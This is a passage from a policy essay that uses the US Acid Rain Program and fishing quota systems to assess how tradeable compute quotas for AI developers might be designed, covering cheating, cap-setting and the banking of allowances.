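Licensees might ask for futures on the allowances themselves. Montero notes that selling in advance can make a few large firms compete harder if they trade only once, but can help them collude if they trade repeatedly. Five licensees would trade in the same market every year, so futures could help them collude.

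## How the US Acid Rain Program ran a working allowance market

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-burning power stations, which can cause acid rain hundreds of miles away. Unlike the thin markets on the Fox River and in southern California, its allowance market covered more than 2,000 generating units. For its first decade the programme worked about as well as its supporters had hoped, and the European Union and others copied it. Then courts and later regulations destroyed the market within a few years.

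### One year under the cap

The programme set limits for generating units, each a boiler and the generator it drives. Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 most polluting units, at 110 plants. Another 182 units joined them, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overview *Acid Rain Program*. Phase II began in 2000 and covered almost every fossil-fuel unit above 25 megawatts. By 2001 the programme covered nearly 2,300 units at 1,000 plants, according to EPA (2016).

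Congress wanted to cut yearly sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Each allowance permitted one ton. EPA's *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet* explains that from 2010 the agency could issue no more than 8.95 million allowances a year, enough to cover about half of what power plants emitted in 1980.

A unit began the year with free allowances:

allowances = emission rate × heat from fuel in an average year between 1985 and 1987

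The rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) in Phase I, and 1.2 pounds in Phase II. A unit that burned 10 trillion Btu of fuel in an average baseline year therefore got 12,500 allowances a year in Phase I and 6,000 in Phase II. The baseline years were over before the law passed, so owners couldn't inflate their baselines. The EPA held back 2.8% of the allowances, sold them at a yearly auction and passed the money to the owners (Ellerman 2003, *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits*).

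Chimney monitors measured emissions continuously. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, found that in 1995 the monitors gave totals about 7% higher than the usual estimates from fuel use, which made the cap about 7% tighter than those estimates implied. The monitors accounted for roughly 7% of companies' compliance spending in Phase I. Estimating from fuel would have been cheaper, but environmental groups didn't trust it.

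Owners could buy and sell allowances anywhere in the 48 mainland states. The EPA recorded transfers in a public registry, but they did not need its approval. Earlier American schemes had required approval and attracted few trades.

Owners had 60 days after the year ended to buy any allowances they still needed, and then the EPA deducted one for each ton emitted. For each ton not covered by an allowance, an owner paid an automatic fine of $2,000 and lost one allowance from the following year.

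Suppose the unit with 6,000 allowances emitted 7,000 tons. At $150 each, the missing allowances would cost $150,000. If the owner didn't buy them, the fine would be $2 million and the EPA would take 1,000 of next year's allowances, so breaking the rule would cost about 14 times as much as obeying it. Nobody had to prove intent or argue in court about the harm. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports nearly 100% compliance.

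Ellerman reports that the earliest allowance trades were made at widely differing prices, but that by mid-1994, six months before the programme started, there was a single national price. Between 1995 and 2002 it ranged from $65 to a little over $200. Few units emitted exactly what their own allowances permitted. In 1999 the average gap between a unit's emission rate and the rate its allowances would have covered was about half the average emission rate.

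### The fall in emissions

Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, a 36% cut, while electricity generated from coal rose by 25%. Emissions dropped below 8.95 million tons in 2007 and reached 5.1 million in 2010. By 2019 they were under 1 million, although by then other regulations were causing most of the reductions.

Emissions fell most sharply at the start. The original Phase I units emitted 8.7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 5.3 million in 1995. Companies cut about twice as much as Phase I required, because they could save spare allowances for the stricter second phase.

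Owners tended to volunteer units whose emissions were falling anyway, and so received allowances for cuts they would have made without the programme. This flaw raised total emissions by less than 2%. A compute regulator that let unlicensed developers opt in would have the same problem, because developers would know their own plans better than the regulator.

### How much money trading saved

In 1997 EPA head Carol Browner pointed out that industry had predicted allowances would cost $1,500 a ton, but they were selling for less than $100. Carlson and colleagues argue that this comparison shows only that the forecasts were too high. Cutting sulphur had become cheaper for everybody, and would have under other rules too. To measure what trading saved, economists have to estimate what reaching the same emissions would have cost without it.

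Carlson and colleagues used records from 1985 to 1994 to estimate what each unit would spend to cut another ton of sulphur dioxide by switching to lower-sulphur coal. From these estimates they calculated the cheapest way for all the units to reach a given emissions total. They compared this with a rule requiring every unit to meet the same emission rate, and with what companies actually did.

| Yearly cost (1995 dollars) | 1995 | 1996 | 2010 (projected) |
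| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same emission rate for every unit | $802 million | $777 million | $1.82 billion |
| Cheapest possible pattern of trading | $552 million | $571 million | $1.04 billion |
| What companies actually did | $832 million | $910 million | |

Trading could have saved $250 million in 1995 and $784 million a year by 2010, or 43% of the cost. But in the first two years, companies spent more than they would have under the uniform rule. Few traded at first, and state regulators had also made trading less attractive. Some regulators approved the cost of scrubbers in advance, so that companies could pass it on to their customers. Scrubbers remove sulphur from exhaust gases. In many states, companies could not recover the cost of purchased allowances until they used them. The estimate of the overspending is probably too high, because it leaves out the cost of changing fuel contracts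 and equipment in a hurry.

*Markets for Clean Air* (2000), a book by Ellerman and colleagues, is more favourable. They estimated that, compared with a programme in which each unit had to stay within its own allowances, trading saved about $360 million a year in Phase I, a third of the cost, and would save $1.92 billion a year in Phase II. But they inferred companies' costs from allowance prices by assuming that the market worked reasonably well, which Carlson and colleagues dispute.

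Both Phase II figures are forecasts. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) instead uses data on 761 coal units in 2002. It estimates owners' costs from their choices among 36 ways of buying coal, with or without a scrubber, then simulates what they would have chosen under a uniform emission rate that produced the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year, or 20% of compliance costs.

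This is so much smaller than the forecasts for two main reasons. First, these units emitted 40% more in 2002 than their allowances for that year, using allowances they had bought or saved, so they faced a much looser limit than the permanent one. Second, fourteen units had installed scrubbers since 1995 at $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when they could have bought allowances for about $160 each. Chan and colleagues estimate that this added $88 million to costs in 2002.

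They call their $200 million estimate a lower bound, partly because a study of one year misses the benefit of saving allowances for later. Their study is still the best evidence on Phase II because it relies on what companies actually did. It suggests that trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a respectable share of a fairly small compliance cost, but not the billions that admirers of trading expected.

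### What cheap coal and cheaper railways did

Much of the fall in costs came from railway deregulation rather than allowances. Laws of 1976 and 1980 let American railways set their own freight rates, and competition brought the rates down. The cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to power stations in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Many plants switched to this coal before any sulphur cap applied, and emissions were already falling. Schmalensee and Stavins report that railway deregulation accounted for about a third of the early cuts in emissions and the programme for the rest.

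According to Carlson and colleagues, cheaper coal lowered the cost of cutting another ton of emissions by about $200 at a typical unit in the decade before 1995, and better technology lowered it by almost $50. Lower freight rates also made trading less valuable by making plants' costs more alike.

A uniform emission rate would also have let companies use the cheaper coal, but a rule forcing plants to install scrubbers, as Congress had considered in the 1980s, would not have. Carlson and colleagues estimate that by 2010 forced scrubbing would have cost $2.6 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for a uniform rate and $1.04 billion with trading. About half the saving therefore came from letting companies choose how to cut emissions, and half from letting them trade.

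A developer with a fixed, non-tradeable compute quota can already choose between one large training run and many experiments, or between buying better chips and writing better software. A regulator could ban trading and still keep the savings from this flexibility.

### Where the pollution went

The EPA treated a ton emitted in Wyoming as equal to a ton emitted in Pennsylvania. Local air-quality rules still applied, and Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the programme did not create significant hot spots, which critics had feared.

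However, trading moved pollution towards people. Low-sulphur coal was cheapest near the western mines, so plants there had spare allowances, which plants in the Midwest and East bought. Chan and colleagues estimated the health damage from all the programme's units in 2002 and compared it with a case in which each unit emitted only what its own allowances permitted, including saved ones that it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, but with trading the damage was $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher and there were about 386 more deaths. Other assumptions about the value of a life and the danger of fine particles put the extra damage between $0.75 billion and $3.4 billion.

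The $2.1 billion covers every unit and the $200 million covers only 761, so the two figures don't show that trading cost more than it saved. For those 761 units, the health damage was $170 million lower than it would have been under a uniform emission rate. But the allowances went to places where a ton of emissions did more harm, because cutting emissions was expensive there. The companies that would pay the most for compute allowances are also likely to be the ones closest to dangerous capabilities.

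### How the market collapsed

Congress designed the program to reduce acid rain, and set the target just short of the point where further cuts would become much more expensive. In 1990 some economists expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs. Over the next decade, researchers found that sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that kill people. Schmalensee and Stavins cite later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, nearly all of them to health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. By those estimates the cap was far too loose, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower it.

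In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a law that would have tightened the cap, but it died in Congress in 2005. The EPA then tried to tighten the cap by regulation, under a different part of the Clean Air Act. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule told plants in many eastern states to surrender two extra allowances for every ton, so each allowance there covered only a third of a ton. Companies could use saved allowances under the new rule, so they rushed to hold more. The price rose from $273 at the 2004 auction to more than $1,200 later in 2005. Hurricanes and damaged railway tracks also raised the price by making cleaner fuels scarce.

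Prices soon fell back as the EPA reconsidered the rule and companies expected lawsuits. North Carolina and others sued in 2006, arguing that the Act requires each state to stop its own pollution from spoiling its neighbours' air, which a state can't guarantee if its companies may buy allowances from anywhere. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the rule. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

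The court later let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it, but companies no longer expected unlimited trade between states. The 2011 replacement gave each state its own cap and allowed only limited trade across state lines. These limits were so strict that companies had little use for the old national allowances, which sold for 56 cents each at the 2012 auction, down from $1,200 at the 2005 peak.

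The air didn't get dirtier, because the new limits were tighter than the old cap. Companies that had cut emissions early and saved their allowances lost out, and they had reason to be wary of the next market. A compute law could avoid much of this by letting the regulator lower the cap inside the trading system, and by setting out in advance what happens to saved allowances when the cap is lowered.

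### Which conditions of its success hold for compute

The Acid Rain Program covered known sources under a single government and capped one measurable output. The sources had cheap ways to cut emissions, harm rose smoothly with emissions, and the target was agreed. A compute cap within one country would also cover known sources under a single government, and would partly share the advantage of one measurable output. If the cap is meant to slow AI development, it would lack cheap ways to cut back, harm that rises smoothly and an agreed target.

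The EPA had a list of every large chimney before the programme began. A regulator that licenses five developers also starts with a list, and it can find out which data centres they use. Unlicensed developers are harder to find, though the very largest can't easily hide.

A single federal agency ran the sulphur programme, and the power plants it regulated could not move abroad. A national compute regulator would have the same authority over its licensees, but they can rent chips in other countries more easily than a power company can move a power station. An international cap would have no such agency unless governments created one. American states and an American court brought down the sulphur market, so having one government does not guarantee that a market will last.

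The Acid Rain Program's approach to measurement carries over only partly to compute. A ton of sulphur dioxide counts the same at every plant, and a monitor in the chimney can measure it regardless of what the electricity is used for. Chips can be metered too, but the FLOP estimate for one training run can vary about fifteenfold depending on the assumptions about speed and utilisation. Unless the quota covers all the compute a company uses, someone also has to sort the work by purpose, which the EPA never had to do.

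Power companies could cut sulphur cheaply, for example by changing their coal, and still sell as much electricity as before. A compute cap meant to save energy is similar, since developers can buy more efficient chips. The comparison fails if the cap is meant to slow AI development, because it then works only if developers build less than they wanted to. The cheap way for a developer to use less compute is to find a better algorithm, which lets it build the same model, or a more capable one, under the same cap.

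Harm from sulphur rises fairly smoothly with emissions, at least across the range that companies could reach by trading. No single plant could cause a national disaster by buying too many allowances, and a year of trades in the wrong direction raised the damage by less than 2%. The penalty also relied on this, because the EPA could make up for an extra ton emitted one year by taking away a ton the next. A later deduction would not make up for excess compute use if one training run is enough to produce a dangerous model.

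Agreement on a limit is the condition that compute quotas are furthest from meeting. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills to reduce sulphur dioxide in the 1980s before they settled on a cut of 10 million tons. The 1990 amendments then passed by 89 votes to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House. Free allowances helped win support, including 3.5 million bonus allowances for companies that installed scrubbers, which protected mining jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. For compute, the proposals range from 10^24 FLOP for a single run to 15% of the compute a company owns, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Even an agreed compute limit would not last as long as the sulphur one, because a ton of sulphur dioxide did as much damage in 2010 as in 1995, while developers get more capability from each FLOP every year.

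## What fishing quotas show about shares, caps and cheating

Fisheries regulators often revise their caps every year because fish stocks rise and fall, whereas the EPA's sulphur cap was fixed. Fishing is therefore a better guide to a compute cap that has to keep up with improving algorithms. There is also plenty of evidence from fishing on how quota holders cheat, and on how often ministers set a cap higher than their scientists advise.

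### The race to fish

A total allowable catch is the most that all boats together may take from a fish stock in a year. If the regulator sets only this total, every crew has a reason to catch fish before the others do. According to *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, owners then buy bigger and faster boats than they need, crews take more risks at sea, and everyone lands fish at once, which lowers the price. Off parts of Alaska, boats have caught the whole limit of Pacific halibut in under a week, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017).

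An individual quota gives each owner a share of the total allowed catch, so nobody gains by racing to fish first. If owners may also sell or lease their share, it is an individual transferable quota. Americans call both kinds "catch shares".

A compute cap without individual quotas would start the same race. The invented country's cap is a quarter of what its five licensees used in the reference year. At that pace they would use it up by the end of March, or sooner if each tried to get ahead of the others. Development would be rushed at the start of every year, even if the regulator wanted it done carefully.

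Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether individual quotas, known as catch shares, slow the race to fish. They compared each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that hadn't. On average, crews with catch shares spread their fishing over an extra month, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017). The halibut season grew from a few days to most of the year, so shops could sell the fish fresh instead of frozen.

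The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for low-value species that boats catch alongside more valuable ones. Crews that spread out their work on the valuable fish may have caught the rest in a shorter period. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a later study of the same 39 fisheries by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, found that prices rose for some species and fell for others.

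A secure individual quota removes the reason to race even if its owner can't sell it, so the compute regulator could get this benefit while banning quota trading.

### Whether quotas save fish stocks

The larger claim for transferable quotas is that they protect the fish. An owner with a permanent right to 20% of the catch also owns 20% of any future increase, and so should want the regulator to set a cap that leaves enough fish to breed.

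Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested whether transferable quotas help prevent collapse, using records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had adopted such quotas. The study counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among the others.

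Regulators may have introduced quotas mainly where fish were already doing well. To allow for this, Costello and his colleagues compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or catching the same kind of fish. The gap in collapse rates shrank to about 7 percentage points, but it widened by about half a point with each further year under quotas, enough to offset the rising trend of collapses elsewhere. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

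In *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, Isaksen and Richter (2018) doubt that such comparisons show cause and effect. Owners may agree to quotas more readily when a fishery is profitable, or a government may impose them in an emergency, and either would distort the result. Isaksen and Richter found that fisheries that adopted quotas were already on a different trend before they did so. They used 50 years of data on some 800 species, with more controls. They also predicted which countries would adopt fishing quotas from their use of quotas for things like water and pollution, which should have little to do with the health of the fish.

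They still found that quotas lowered the chance of collapse by about 7 to 8% on average, but the effect took a decade to appear. Tradeable quotas worked better than non-tradeable ones, and quotas worked better for fast-growing species. For the few stocks with direct population estimates, the effect was not statistically significant.

A second problem is that Costello and his colleagues compared quota fisheries with all others, including those with no catch limit. Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, point out that this mixes up the effect of dividing a cap with the effect of having one. They also question a finding that catches tripled in the 20 years after quotas began, because standard fishery models can't produce such a rise in a typical stock. They suggest that some of the increase came from better catch records, which are often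 introduced along with quotas.

Better records would also make a quota fishery look less collapsed, since the usual definition of collapse depends on recorded catches. Similarly, when a compute regulator replaces companies' own estimates with meters, recorded use may rise even if nobody has done more computing. Recorded sulphur emissions rose in this way when the EPA fitted chimney monitors.

Quotas backed by a cap probably help fish stocks, but slowly and by less than the first study suggested. It is still unclear how much of this benefit comes from trade.

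### New Zealand's fixed tonnages

New Zealand put most of its fisheries under transferable quotas on 1 October 1986. *ITQs in New Zealand* (1992) is a first-hand account by Mace and Sissenwine, who both worked for the government's fisheries research centre in those years.

Officials first calculated each fisher's catch history as the average of the best two of three recent years. About 1,400 of the 1,800 fishers who received a figure appealed, and many got a larger one. Snapper fishers' histories added up to 12,200 tonnes a year, although they had caught only 8,600 tonnes in the year before quotas began. The new limit was 6,500 tonnes, so the government removed 5,700 tonnes, including 3,600 tonnes that nobody had been catching.

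Across all species, the government paid NZ$42.4 million to buy back 15,700 tonnes of quota. It removed another 9,500 tonnes by cutting everyone's quota proportionally, and the threat of such cuts probably kept sellers' prices down. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that fishers had exaggerated their catches because they expected quotas, and that much of the money was wasted.

Each remaining quota gave its owner the right to catch a fixed number of tonnes a year forever. Officials wanted owners to have something certain to invest in. If the catch limit had to change, the government would buy or sell quota at the market price, and it expected mostly to sell.

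At first the government earned NZ$84.2 million from selling and leasing quota. Most of this came from hoki, after officials raised the limit from 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes. They relied partly on a single sonar survey, which later turned out to be a gross overestimate. A government that earns money by issuing more quota has a reason to accept optimistic figures, as would one that auctioned compute allowances.

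Then scientists found that orange roughy, a valuable deep-sea fish, was far less productive than they had believed. The catch limit for the largest stock was three times the most optimistic estimate of the sustainable catch. Buying back enough roughy quota would have cost NZ$60 million to NZ$150 million. Officials had planned a fund for such purchases but never created it, and the government had spent the quota revenue on other things. After the first buyback, the government never bought quota to lower a limit.

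On 1 April 1990, the government changed every quota from a fixed amount into a percentage:

quota = owner's share × total allowable catch

After that, lowering the limit automatically lowered everyone's quota, and the government no longer had to buy anything. According to option4, a campaign group for recreational fishers, the change moved the risk of a shrinking stock from the state to the industry.

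In return, the government froze quota owners' royalties for five years and promised to hand the money back as compensation for cuts. But most of the royalties came from quota for the species that needed the largest cuts, so the fund shrank as the cuts grew. Owners sued for NZ$150 million, and the two sides settled out of court.

Setting quotas as percentages of the catch limit made large cuts possible. The limit for one roughy stock fell from 12,000 to 1,900 tonnes, and the limit for the largest stock fell from 32,800 to 23,800. Scientists thought the largest stock could support a catch of only 7,000 to 9,000 tonnes, but the industry opposed further cuts and the government postponed them.

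### A 20% cut in compute

Suppose the invented country has given each of its five licensees a permanent right to ten lots of 10^26 FLOP a year, and now wants to lower the total cap from 50 lots to 40. Each lot is worth about $40 million a year to the licensees. If investors expect a 10% yearly return, the permanent right to one lot should sell for about $400 million.

| | Fixed amounts | Percentage shares |
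| --- | --- | --- |
| What each licensee owns | 10 lots a year | 20% of the cap |
| How the regulator makes the cut | It buys back 10 lots | It announces a cap of 40 lots |
| Cost to the government | About $4 billion | Nothing |
| Cost to each licensee | Nothing, because the price covers its loss | 2 lots, worth about $80 million a year |

The fixed system would probably cost more than $4 billion, because five sellers would know that the regulator had to buy. It might also be hard to agree on a fair price. In New Zealand, buyers paid from NZ$13 to NZ$16,500 per tonne for snapper quota.

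A single 20% cut would also not keep up with better algorithms. To offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the regulator would have to buy 33 lots in the first year, for more than $13 billion. In practice it would leave the cap too high, as New Zealand did.

Compute quotas should therefore be percentages of the cap, or allowances that expire at the end of each year. The law should state from the start that the regulator may lower the cap without paying compensation. New Zealand ended up in court because it had to negotiate that change after fishing quota owners had bought fixed amounts.

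A drawback of percentage shares is that every holder gains when the total goes up. Mace and Sissenwine expected owners to press harder for higher limits after the change, particularly when fish seemed plentiful. Five AI developers with shares in one cap would have the same reason to lobby together for a higher one.

### Discards and false labels

A fishing quota usually counts the fish a boat brings ashore. Crews can therefore throw back small or cheap fish, most of them dead or dying, and save their quota for more valuable ones. New Zealand banned this practice, called highgrading, but it happened anyway. It was probably common among snapper boats, because Japanese buyers paid extra for fish in perfect condition. Nobody measured how much fish New Zealand's crews discarded.

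AI developers could do the same if the quota counted only the training runs behind released models. A company could start many runs, abandon the weaker ones and report only the best. Counting failed runs would prevent this, which is a strong reason to include them.

Fishers also exceed their quotas by accident, because they can't fully control what their nets catch. In 1987–88, boats in New Zealand took more than the limit for 33 of the 169 stocks, in one case by 74%. Officials let owners exceed a quota by up to 10% if they gave up some of the next year's quota. Owners could also buy quota to cover fish they had already landed. Developers have much more control over how much compute a run uses than fishers have over their catch, so a compute regulator could allow less slack.

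The best-known case of deliberate cheating is Carlos Rafael's. He ran one of the largest fishing businesses in the United States from New Bedford, Massachusetts, and misreported about 782,812 pounds of fish between 2012 and January 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced*. His boats landed cod, sole and other species with strict quotas, which he reported as haddock or another plentiful fish. He then sold much of the catch to a New York wholesaler for duffel bags of cash.

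Rafael owned both the boats and the dealer that handled their fish, so regulators could not check the boats' reports against an independent buyer's, as they normally can. The charges came from an undercover operation in which federal agents posed as gangsters who wanted to buy his company.

A judge sentenced Carlos Rafael to 46 months in prison in 2017. In a 2019 civil settlement, he paid a penalty of about $3 million, accepted a lifetime ban from commercial fishing and had to sell his boats and permits, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael*. He kept the proceeds of the sale. Seventeen of his captains also lost their operator permits for 20 to 200 days.

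A developer can relabel capabilities research as safety work or serving customers, much as a fisher can relabel cod as haddock. The reported total is still correct, so a meter that measures only total catch or compute would not detect the false label. A quota on all compute used for development gives developers fewer ways to mislabel their use than a quota on capabilities research alone.

The regulator should also get its records from someone other than the developer. If a developer rents chips, the cloud company has its own bills and logs. But a developer that owns its data centres, such as Google, supplies both sets of figures, as Rafael did. Rafael also held his 32 boats through separate shell companies, so a compute law would need rules for affiliated firms.

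### Fewer owners, and owners who don't fish

Transferable quotas tend to become concentrated among fewer owners. In New Zealand, the ten largest owners' share of all quota rose from 57% to 80% within about two years. The law already barred any company from owning more than 20% of the quota for a species, or 35% in one area, but a few companies could still build up large holdings across many species. In New England, Mongabay reports, the number of boats fishing for cod, haddock and similar species fell from 601 to 450 after catch shares began, and about 20% of the businesses took 85% of the earnings.

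Economists often regard consolidation as the purpose of trading quotas, because the most efficient boats buy out the rest. However, crews and coastal towns lose work, and newcomers must buy quota to start fishing. Halibut quota in parts of Alaska sold for about $60 a pound in 2017. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so consolidation could leave one or two. A limit on how much quota one company may hold would have to apply to everything the company controls.

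Some owners stop fishing and lease out their quota. Isaksen and Richter note that the people who fish may then have little reason to look after the stock, because they are working for "absentee landlords". Alaska's halibut rules try to prevent this. With a few exceptions, only individuals may buy quota, and they must fish it themselves rather than lease it.

A developer that received free compute quota could likewise stop building frontier models and rent out its quota. That would waste public money, and it could also weaken safety if the licence conditions applied only to the quota's owner while the company renting it did the training, so both should need a licence. The regulator could also let quota lapse when its owner stops developing models, although some owners would then run pointless work to keep it.

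### Limits above scientific advice

Cheating matters less when the cap itself is too high. European Union ministers agree catch limits for the Atlantic and the North Sea each year. Carpenter et al., in *Landing the blame*, found that the ministers set these limits an average of 20% above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015. World Fishing reports that seven in ten limits exceeded the advice, and that Spain and Portugal had obtained the largest excess, at 37% each.

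Each EU country has a fixed percentage of most catch limits, so a minister who wants more fish for the home fleet has to argue for a larger total. That fleet gets its extra fish immediately, while every country shares the damage to the stock later. Governments in the first phase of Europe's carbon market were generous with allowances for much the same reason.

The average excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, which suggests that repeated publication of the advice, or pressure from campaigners and new laws, can reduce the excess. For 2026, ministers set 81% of the EU's own Atlantic limits at levels meant to give the largest sustainable catch, according to the European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026*.

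Britain, which now negotiates for itself, does worse. *Against the evidence* (Hutchins, 2026) reports a government assessment that found 58% of Britain's catch limits for 2026 were above the advice, the sixth year in a row that more than half were. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the limits above the advice included small ones for badly depleted fish that crews can't avoid catching with other species. Some of the excess is therefore a deliberate choice to keep other fisheries open.

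Countries sometimes fail to agree on any limit. According to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025), the states that share the north-east Atlantic's mackerel did not agree on a limit for 2026, and the EU adopted its own provisional quota for six months. An international compute cap could fail in the same way if governments could not agree on their shares.

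Newfoundland's cod fishery is the worst case. In 1989, Canadian government scientists realised they had been overestimating the stock and advised a limit of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's. The government feared job losses and set the limit at 235,000. In July 1992, with the cod almost gone, it closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The ban on commercial fishing lasted until 2024.

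Ministers in Newfoundland overruled a scientific estimate of how much fishing was safe. There is no agreed way to estimate how much compute is safe, so a government under pressure would find it even easier to set a high cap. Having an independent body set the cap would help, but only if ministers could not easily override it.

### Why developers have less reason to conserve

Fish breed, so fishers who catch less now may be able to catch more later. Suppose an owner with 20% of the quota supports a one-year cut of 1,000 tonnes, giving up 200 tonnes. If the larger stock then lets the regulator raise the annual limit by 300 tonnes, the owner can catch 60 tonnes more each year and recovers the loss in under four years.

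A compute quota works differently from a fishing quota because unused computing time does not grow. A licensee that supports the 20% cut gives up $80 million a year, and in return the world gets a lower risk of disaster. If that lower risk is worth $10 billion a year, shared equally among 8 billion people, a company's 5,000 employees would together receive about $6,000 of it a year.

Fisheries for slow-growing fish are the closest comparison to compute. Boats can take only about 1.5 to 2.5% of an untouched orange roughy stock each year without running it down. A quota owner might earn more by catching the fish now and investing the money, and New Zealand's orange roughy quota owners opposed cuts even when scientists warned of a collapse. This fits Isaksen and Richter's finding that quotas work best for fast-growing species.

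A compute regulator can't use the value of quotas to choose its cap, as the economist Ragnar Arnason has suggested for fisheries. Nowlis and van Benthem describe his argument that the best catch limit is the one that maximizes the total value of the quotas, because their price reflects the future health of the stock. The price of compute quotas would reflect what developers could earn from better models, but almost none of the risk to everyone else. Because developers want so much more compute, choosing the cap this way would mean raising it many times over.

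Developers do have some stake in safety. They could face lawsuits, and a disaster at one company might lead the government to shut down all five. That gives each licensee a reason to want strict rules for its competitors, and perhaps to report them when they cheat, but much less reason to ask for a smaller quota itself.

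## Saving, borrowing and limiting the price of allowances

The regulator has to decide whether licensees may save allowances for later years (banking) or use later years' allowances early (borrowing), and whether to limit how far the price of allowances can rise or fall. A saved allowance becomes more useful over time, because a given number of FLOP trains a better model every year. If the cap is meant to slow AI development, saving should probably be tightly limited at first, and a guaranteed maximum price would be the most dangerous of these options.

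### What saving does to the price

Companies like to save allowances because their needs vary from year to year. EPA's *Lessons in Environmental Markets and Innovation* (2002), an evaluation of the smog market around Los Angeles, mentions companies that want to choose when to buy new equipment or to insure against a busy year. Saving also rewards early cuts in emissions, as it did under the American sulphur cap. AI developers would have similar reasons to save, since chips can arrive late and a training run that fails in November may need repeating in January.

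When licensees can freely save allowances, prices in different years are linked. Suppose a lot of 10^26 FLOP sells for $40 million, the interest rate is 10%, and everyone expects a price of $60 million next year. Licensees could make 50% by buying a lot now and saving it, so they would buy, raising today's price and lowering next year's, until the expected gain is only 10%. If they expected next year's price to be $40 million again, they would sell their saved lots and put the money in the bank. So while anybody holds saved allowances, the expected price rises at the rate of interest, for example from $40 million to $44 million and then $48.4 million. Traders who dislike risk may want a slightly higher return.

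Once the saved allowances run out, the price can rise more slowly than that, or fall. Without borrowing, nobody can use next year's allowances early to profit from the difference.

Improving algorithms give licensees another strong reason to save compute allowances. If a FLOP achieves three times as much next year, next year's allowances will probably be worth much more, so licensees will save today's until the prices come into line. This shifts development from the early years of the cap to later ones, when models are more capable and a slowdown is more valuable.

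### Saving up for one enormous run

Suppose licensee E has a quota of 10^27 FLOP a year, leaves it unused for two years, and in the third year makes a single run of 3 × 10^27. If the other four licensees use their quotas in full each year, the five use 7 × 10^27 FLOP in the third year, 40% more than that year's cap, though the three-year total is unchanged.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, E's run is equivalent to 27 × 10^27 FLOP at first-year efficiency. Using each quota as it came would have given E 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 × 10^27 over the three years, so waiting roughly doubles its effective compute. A falling cap makes the imbalance worse. If the regulator cuts each year's quota to a third of the previous year's to offset better algorithms, E can save up 1.44 × 10^27 FLOP by the third year, which is 13 times its quota for that year.

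E would need about 190,000 H100s running at half speed for a year. It could use the same chips to serve customers while it waited. Its saved allowances would then let it legally switch this compute overhang to training.

A developer that stopped all development for two years would lose staff and customers, so E would more likely save only part of its quota. But a large developer could save half of its quota and still release new models every year.

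The table shows how much compute E could use in the third year under different rules, if it saves everything it can and quotas stay at 10^27 FLOP a year.

| Rule | E's total in the third year (10^27 FLOP) | Largest run within that year (10^27 FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free saving | 3 | 3 |
| Allowances expire at the end of the year | 1 | 1 |
| Allowances last one extra year | 2 | 2 |
| Saved allowances lose half their value each year | 1.75 | 1.75 |
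| Saved allowances lose two-thirds of their value each year | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| No licensee may hold or use more than 1.5 × 10^27 in a year | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No single run may exceed 10^27 | 3 | 1 |

Expiry is the simplest remedy. Its main drawback is that a licensee with allowances left in December will use them on work of little value, although letting it keep, say, 5% would reduce the waste. Even with expiry, a run that starts in November and ends in February can draw on two years' quotas, so E could still make a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP with about half a million H100s. The regulator can prevent this by limiting use over any 12 months instead of each calendar year.

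Discounting saved allowances by two-thirds a year exactly cancels a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. E's 1.44 × 10^27 FLOP in the third year is equivalent to 13 × 10^27 FLOP at first-year efficiency, the same as if it had never saved. But estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6-fold upwards, and if the discount is too small, licensees will still profit by waiting.

A holding limit works at any rate of progress. It has to cover use as well as holdings, or a licensee could surrender 15 lots in spring and buy 15 more in summer. A ceiling on each run prevents enormous runs but, as with trade, still lets E do many more experiments.

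For a cap meant to slow development, it seems best to have allowances expire after 12 months, with a small carry-over, and to set a ceiling on runs in case the accounting fails. If the cap is meant only to save energy, letting developers save allowances without limit is fairly harmless, because electricity saved one year makes up for extra use in another.

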